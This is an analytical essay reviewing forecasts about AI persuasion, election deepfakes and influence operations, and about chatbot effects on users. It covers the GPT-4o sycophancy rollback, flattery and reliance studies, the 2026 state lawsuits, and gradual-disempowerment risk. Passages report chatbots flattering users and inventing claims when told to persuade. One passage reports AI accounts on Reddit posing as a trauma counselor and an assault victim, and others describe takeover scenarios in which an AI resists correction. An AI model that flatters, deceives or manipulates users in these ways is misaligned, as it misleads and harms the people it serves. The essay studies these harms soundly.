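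Barnes estimated that the whole danger was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems that seek power for themselves. She also warned that culture-war topics attract exaggerated fears, and said social media probably did not increase polarization. Scott Alexander, who was more skeptical still, asked on Astral Codex Ten whether a hundred more writers would add much to anti-vaccine propaganda when ten were already pitching it to different audiences.

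### The elections of 2024

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and named AI as an amplifier.

After the US election, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked such fears against every case in a *WIRED* database. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their results as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no attempt to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. The other 39 included four financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred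 dollars for each deceptive case.

"Cheap fakes", such as misleading edits and staged scenes, were also far more common than AI-generated fakes. In the US election, the News Literacy Project found seven cheap fakes for every AI-generated one. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

The most notorious American case was a phone message that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. It reached up to 20,000 voters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Even if one in 20 had stayed home, at most 1,000 votes would have been lost in a contest Biden won by tens of thousands. Tech Policy Press also reported that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed the results of the British, French, European or American elections.

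The audit is good evidence that deepfakes did not swamp these elections, but weaker evidence about other uses of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan counted items rather than viewers, so a fake that millions saw counts the same as one that hardly anybody saw. Their cost comparison also works best for single fakes. At $300 each, 10,000 versions of a message would cost $3 million to make by hand and very little with a language model. A list of cases that journalists noticed would probably miss that kind of campaign. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the database might have many gaps. Before the elections, they had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation.

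The fake most likely to have affected an election was a recording that spread two days before Slovakia's vote in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost by about five points, and nobody has shown how many votes the recording changed.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that mass persuasion is hard whatever tools people use. They cited a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta during the 2024 presidential race, and a propagandist with a language model has to compete with those ads for the attention of voters who mostly decided long ago.

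### When a chatbot argues politics

Conversation is a different matter, as Barnes had suspected. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published the largest trials of political chatbots so far.

In a study published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 people in Britain and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to change their minds, and rated it again. In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States (2,306 participants), Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118).

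| Trial | Who was talking to the chatbot | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, most persuasive version | People with any view on the issue | 15.9 |
| United States, chatbot for Harris | Likely Trump voters | 3.9 |
| United States, chatbot for Trump | Likely Harris voters | 1.5 |
| Canada and Poland | Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate | About 10 |

These are large effects for political persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original shift remained.

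In the trials, extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to personal details about the participant added less than a percentage point. This counts against the 2018 forecast about swing districts, because Brundage and colleagues had expected personalized messages to be especially effective.

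The most persuasive tactic was to pack the conversation with factual claims, but this made the models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from about 78 percent to 62 percent. In Lin's trials, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. In earlier Anthropic research cited by the University of Sydney, the chatbot Claude 3 was most persuasive when it was allowed to make things up.

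Persuasion does not require falsehood, though. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a conversation with GPT-4, which used mostly accurate evidence, reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

These trials are hard to translate into election results because the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbots, and a campaign would struggle to get people to talk to its chatbot at all. If a party persuaded 5 percent of its opponents' voters to have such a conversation, and 40 percent of the 3.9-point American effect remained after a month, the average opposing voter would have moved by about 0.08 points (0.05 × 3.9 × 0.4).

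A company whose assistant people already use every day would not have that problem, and Barnes worried about this situation. Kokotajlo told Collier that a company trying to sway its users would bias the assistant too slightly for outsiders to notice. He did not believe any company was doing this, partly because no employee had come forward to say so.

### Influence operations since 2024

Most forecasters first feared covert propaganda campaigns. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had stopped five, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None had scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

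AI did help some propagandists work faster. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a website linked to a Russian operation. In 2023, the site began using a language model to rewrite articles. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as its earlier ones. OpenAI had predicted something close to this in 2019.

The latest cases combine AI with much older methods. The Record described two in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). Russian operators set up a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles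 published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

In both campaigns, the successful part relied on someone else's credibility. When an editor ran an article by an invented journalist, it reached readers that a thousand fake accounts could not. However, OpenAI can describe only the operations that used its products and that it caught, and it has an interest in showing that it catches them.

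Other propaganda operations may be better hidden. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that described files on more than a hundred members of the US Congress and a system for producing propaganda tailored to individuals. The company denied running such a system. If the documents are accurate, the plan closely resembles the personalized disinformation in the 2018 forecast, but nobody has measured whether it worked.

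### The forecasts marked

In this table, "early" means that the event happened after the date the forecaster gave.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues: realistic fake videos of leaders within five years | February 2018 | Crude in 2022, convincing by about 2024 | Early |
| Brundage and colleagues: forgery makes real evidence easier to deny | February 2018 | Politicians do this, and it worked in experiments with written reports | Right |
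| Brundage and colleagues: personalized disinformation in swing districts within five years | February 2018 | No known large campaign by 2023; personalization added little in trials | Wrong |
| OpenAI: people use GPT-2 for fake news and abuse on a large scale | February 2019 | Staff found no direct misuse in public forums in nine months | Wrong |
| Solaiman and colleagues: an easy public tool makes text at scale, and people misuse it | November 2019 | ChatGPT in 2022, then several state campaigns | Right |
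| Kokotajlo: slow progress in persuasion tools and some decline in public reasoning | November 2020 | Tools improved; nobody has measured the decline | Undecided |
| Kokotajlo: AI accounts promote much US political content by 2024 | August 2021 | Little sign of it, but outsiders cannot count such accounts | Undecided |
| Kokotajlo: four separate internet territories by 2026 | August 2021 | Some partisan networks, but most people still share the large platforms | Wrong |
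| Barnes: AI conversation overcomes the limits of mass persuasion | December 2021 | Large effects in trials, partly lasting a month | Right |
| Barnes: half of people trust a persuasive AI over other sources (15 percent chance) | December 2021 | No trial has tested this | Undecided |

The forecasters predicted what the technology would be able to do more accurately than how political operators would use it. They were least accurate about its effects on whole societies, where they also had the least evidence.

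### Too much 2016

Several of these forecasts resemble the propaganda around the 2016 US election, with AI making it cheaper to produce. Brundage and colleagues wrote about swing districts and fake news a year after the vote, and Kokotajlo imagined the Internet Research Agency using language models. But the agency's posts had been a tiny fraction of what Americans saw on Facebook. If its writers had little effect, automating their work would not necessarily change much.

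Suppose a propagandist spends $100,000, of which $10,000 pays writers and $90,000 buys an audience. If AI makes the writing free, the propagandist can spend the whole sum on the audience, which grows by only 11 percent. In conversation, though, most of the cost is labor. A human canvasser who earns $20 an hour and holds six conversations an hour costs $3.33 per conversation. If a chatbot could do it for 3 cents, the same money would buy about a hundred times as many conversations, provided enough voters agreed to talk. The forecasters who started from the troll farms of 2016 mostly worried about cheaper writing, while Barnes saw that cheaper conversation mattered more.

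So people did overcorrect somewhat, though existential-risk researchers did so less than others. Kokotajlo gave persuasion tools a 5 percent chance of being the top priority, and Barnes considered them a secondary danger. Neither made as strong a claim as the World Economic Forum did in 2024. Simon and Altay see the wider alarm as the latest in a cycle of panics about new technology. They argue that it can lower people's trust in democracy and distract from more serious threats to elections, such as laws that keep people from voting and the intimidation of election officials.

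### Defenses and blind spots

Forecasters can reply that the harm was small because people prepared for it, and there is some evidence for this. Influencers and political consultants interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* (2025) tended to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. US regulators fined the man behind the Biden calls $6 million. In *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, the R Street Institute counted 20 states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of which had passed theirs in 2024.

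Defenses are probably not the whole explanation. American state laws cannot account for the shortage of deepfakes in Bangladesh, and a foreign intelligence agency has no reputation to protect. In 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a language model that people could run on their own computers without any company monitoring their use. The Knight First Amendment Institute reported no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with it or any other language model.

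A better reply is that the harms are poorly measured. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, treats the known cases as a minimum, since victims and companies often keep incidents private. He also worries less about individual fakes than about their effect on trust. If anyone can cheaply forge a document or a voice, courts, newspapers and banks have to spend more on checking, and some people may stop believing real evidence too. In one of his cases, an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after a video meeting with what seemed to be senior colleagues. An audit of election deepfakes would record none of these effects. But Ferrara gives examples and doesn't measure a decline in trust, and much of his argument is still a forecast.

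An experiment on Reddit gives a better idea of how much AI persuasion could go unnoticed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than a thousand comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as a trauma counselor or a victim of sexual assault. Apparently nobody noticed until the researchers told the moderators afterward. The forum's users, who had not consented to the experiment, were furious.

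If a small university team could do that, a government probably could too. Only the platforms have the data to search their whole networks for such accounts, and they have made it harder for outsiders to look. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to track what spread on Facebook, in August 2024, less than three months before the US election.

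## Effects of chatbots on users and public knowledge

The Zurich researchers on Reddit set out to change people's minds, but most chatbot conversations have no such purpose. People ask a company's product about homework, a rash or a failing marriage, and the company hopes they will keep using it. Any harm would come from ordinary commercial use, as it did with ranked feeds. Chatbots are therefore the closest test of whether existential-risk researchers repeated their delay in paying attention to social media.

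### How approval turns into flattery

Developers first train a chatbot to predict text, then adjust it to produce replies that score well. Part of the score comes from people who compare replies or press a thumbs-up button. Because people tend to like agreement, this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or bad for them. Social media companies train their feeds in a similar way to show whatever holds attention.

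Suppose a user asks whether to quit a steady job for an unpromising business. An honest reply advises against it, and a flattering one calls the plan brave. In this invented example, the honest reply scores 0.8 on the developer's main quality measure and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
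|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Once users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count for more than a third of the score, the flattering reply outscores the other one. Training then makes flattering replies more likely, even though nobody at the company asked for them.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, went wrong:

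1. Developers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
2. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.
3. The standard tests looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
4. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update anyway.
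5. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The model now praised users too much, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.
6. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behavior problems, even when users' ratings looked good.

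This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company called its diagnosis an early assessment. The account is still unusually good evidence for the mechanism, because Facebook's comparable decisions became public only through leaks. The third step may matter most for the future, because the users in the trial could not reveal the fault, which was that they liked the model too much.

Models can apparently learn flattery from human writing as well as from users' approval. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, reported that models agreed with users' stated views about as often before training on human feedback as after it. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the training score would therefore reduce flattery but not eliminate it.

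### What flattery does to users

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

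The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and a chatbot's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to apologize or make amends was half a point lower. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

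In the version that *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,405 people. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

These results show that flattery affects people and that they prefer it, so a company that removes it may lose customers. OpenAI encountered that preference in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The experiments measured only what people said they would do, not whether they later apologized. They also compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, so part of the difference may be that the franker one made people more contrite than they would have been alone.

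### Loneliness and reliance

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, an MIT Media Lab project with OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied emotional reliance. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

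The choice of voice or text made little difference. Voice users ended up less lonely than text users by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so a bad month might have led some of them to talk to it more.

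Fang and colleagues also had no group that went without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included one, but it was a smaller study. Its 183 participants spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives, though the study could have been too small to detect a modest one.

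Both experiments concern light use. The average participant in the MIT study spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent 28. The experiments therefore reveal little about the people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, whom averages hide. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, also analyzed more than 3 million real conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook was similarly concentrated.

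### Delusions

The most serious reports are of people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. One plausible mechanism is that users mistake a sycophantic chatbot's agreement for evidence. For example, a user might think there is a 10 percent chance that he has made a great discovery in physics, and assume that a chatbot would agree with him 80 percent of the time if he were right and 30 percent of the time if he were wrong. Each agreement would then multiply his odds by 80/30, or about 2.7. If he treats the agreements as independent, his confidence rises to 68 percent after three and 94 percent after five. But a sycophantic chatbot agrees whether he is right or wrong, so his confidence should still be 10 percent.

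There is little evidence that chatbots often cause psychosis. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year whose psychosis involved a chatbot, but such cases cannot show how many of the patients would have fallen ill anyway. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users, so those shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

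The numbers are large because ChatGPT has so many users. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so if one user in 1,400 shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that does not suggest that the chatbot is causing an epidemic. It doesn't rule out harm either, because OpenAI counted only people whose messages showed signs of illness, and many ill people's messages would not. Researchers cannot ethically try to induce delusions, but they could compare hospital admissions before and after a company changes its model. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

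### The lawsuits of 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed eight separate suits in state courts but coordinated them and shared lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence.

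OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It added that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average could still include a few teenagers who spend many hours a day on it.

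No court has ruled on these claims. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all of the incidents may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, although the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of that version's protections do not work as intended. Politics may also be a factor in the lawsuit, since seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But concern extends beyond one party, since 42 attorneys general sent the company a subpoena in June. Uko, writing for Tom's Hardware, described the subpoena as a way to gather information and not a finding of wrongdoing.

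OpenAI's own account of April 2025 supports part of the states' case. It shows that training on users' approval probably made a model more sycophantic, and that the company released the model despite its testers' unease. It does not show that OpenAI wanted people to become dependent. Seven private suits went further in November 2025, claiming that the company knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). That claim concerns the model's original release in 2024 and also remains an allegation.

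Litigation over social media has gone further. TNW (2026) reported that in March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable for negligence over social media addiction in minors and awarded a combined $381 million. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. By then Facebook had been ranking its feed for almost 17 years, whereas the states sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

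The new suits also combine complaints about flattery and bad medical advice with complaints about AI agents that have hacked into other companies, two subjects that are usually kept separate. Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its alignment with human values can be demonstrated. Consumer protection lawyers are now raising the field's central worry, though no court has yet decided whether the chatbot harmed its users.

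### Who saw it coming

The earliest warning came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements into questions, as a therapist might. He was alarmed by how quickly users confided in it, and in 1976 he wrote a book arguing against handing human judgment to machines.

AI ethics scholars returned to the subject once language models became fluent. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that readers attribute meaning and intent to text produced without either. That December Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, listed 21 risks from language models, including that people who think of a chatbot as human would trust it too much and confide in it unwisely. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in August 2023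 whether chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, nearly two years before such cases became news.

Writers in the field were just as early but had different worries. In March 2019 Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described a future in which machines optimize whatever is easy to measure. In that future, human reasoning slowly loses out to manipulation that improves by trial and error, and people lose control without any dramatic event. In September 2021 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy called models that single-mindedly pursue human approval "sycophants". Three months later Barnes imagined AI companions that influence their users as a charismatic partner would.

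Perez and colleagues then found that their largest models matched the user's stated view in more than 90 percent of answers to questions about philosophy and about AI research. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five chatbots and found sycophancy in all of them. Human raters in the study sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Eighteen months later, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signal.

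By the time Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* in April 2024, the two groups were working together. Iason Gabriel led the project, and its more than 50 authors included Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. They treated an assistant as misaligned if it favored its developer's interests too heavily over those of its user or society. They also warned about emotional dependence and about chatbots that seem human.

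Existential-risk researchers were ahead of others in studying sycophancy and roughly level with them on reliance, a much better record than theirs on social media feeds. But most alignment researchers were interested in sycophancy mainly as a sign that approval is a poor guide for training far more capable systems. The main studies of its effects on users came from university computer scientists and psychologists. Early knowledge also did not prevent the harm. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching emotional reliance before April 2025, but the company had not yet made that research part of the tests that decide whether it releases a model.

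### Catastrophe without a takeover

In the best-known account of AI catastrophe, a system with the wrong goal becomes powerful enough to resist correction, and people lose control in one decisive episode. A flattering chatbot hardly fits that account, but other theories give more weight to slow harm.

In January 2024, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had earlier simulated feeds that tamper with their users, distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, lost trust and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they make a society less resilient, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

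Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed a different route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). One of them was David Krueger, whose experiments had shown how selection can favor feeds that change their users. Their argument has four steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in all of these roles.
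3. Competition will push companies and states to use it, and those that refuse will fall behind.
4. Institutions will then have less reason to serve people, who will have lost the means of forcing them to.

This could happen without any AI rebelling. Chatbots would contribute to it mainly by changing culture, if people come to prefer machines as friends, advisers and storytellers.

The work closest to epistemic security is *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google. Several of them, including Gabriel, also worked on the 2024 report. They expect AI agents to act as journalists, archivists, teachers and scientists with little supervision, and cite an estimate that AI already writes at least part of about 9 percent of US news articles. They see large benefits, such as tutoring that adapts to each student. They also fear, but do not measure,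 "cognitive deskilling", in which people lose abilities they no longer practice, and "epistemic drift", in which poorly calibrated agents pull shared knowledge away from human standards.

| Account | What does the damage | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | An AI with the wrong goal | It can prevent people from correcting it |
| Kasirzadeh | Many limited harms, then a shock | Society has lost the capacity to rebuild |
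| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces people in institutions | People have no leverage left |
| Marchal and colleagues | People depend on AI for knowledge | They do not claim that it would be |

### Can societies recover?

The main objection to these theories is that people have time to notice and correct slow harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify the failure of democratic institutions under AI disinformation as a recoverable catastrophe, although they also discuss "epistemic erosion" as a risk that accumulates. By that standard, most of chatbots' effects on public knowledge would be harmful but reversible.

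Damage to a society can become irreversible if it also weakens people's ability to repair it. As an invented example, suppose damage is measured on a scale from 0 to 40, and some new damage occurs each year. If people always repaired a fifth of the total each year, they would recover from any shock. But suppose repair gets harder as damage grows, so that they repair 0.2 × *D* × (1 − *D*/40) points a year, where *D* is the current damage.

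| New damage per year | Damage settles at | Point of no return | A shock adds 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 30 | Reaches 25, then recovers |
| 1.875 | 15 | 25 | Reaches 30, then keeps growing |

If new damage each year is a quarter higher, the same shock causes a permanent collapse instead of a setback. Kasirzadeh's idea is therefore coherent, and societies' recovery from earlier shocks does not refute it. But this result depends on the assumption about repair, and nobody has measured how a society's capacity to correct itself changes as its public knowledge gets worse.

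The GPT-4o case offers limited, mixed evidence. Users and staff noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI reversed it in less than a week, but the failure was severe and easy to see. Milder flattery was still common in the models Cheng and colleagues tested, partly because users do not experience it as a fault.

Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer to the objection, because in their account people lose the power to repair the damage even if they can see it. The last step of their argument is the weakest. Voters and owners might keep legal control over AI systems that do all the work, as shareholders control companies they never visit. If those systems faithfully served their users, they could also warn users that they were losing influence. The danger then depends on whether every country or company that acted on the warning would fall behind its competitors.

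### Company frameworks

The large AI companies publish frameworks that commit them to test new models for dangerous abilities. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, covered persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as a medium risk and the other three categories as low.

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the problem through its rules for models' behavior, limits on political use, and investigations of misuse. Nine days later it began to release the sycophantic update. Keeping the category would probably not have helped, though, because the old tests measured whether the model could change people's political opinions, and sycophancy mostly makes people surer of the opinions they already have.

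Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It defined this as an ability that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks. Chin (2025) noted in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, did not include it among the dangers its members agree on. Chin also treated gradual loss of control separately from sudden loss of control, and noted that companies' tests typically cover only the latter.

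OpenAI handles ordinary reliance elsewhere. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. This addition is a sensible response to the harm Fang and colleagues were looking for, and it may protect individual users well.

A framework that assesses whether one model could cause severe harm does less about the dangers that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe, because ten models that each do a tenth of that harm would all pass. A company can test its own chatbot, but it cannot see what people ask its rivals' chatbots, or how much a school, a newsroom or a ministry depends on all of them together. Only a government or an independent institute with data from every large company could measure that.
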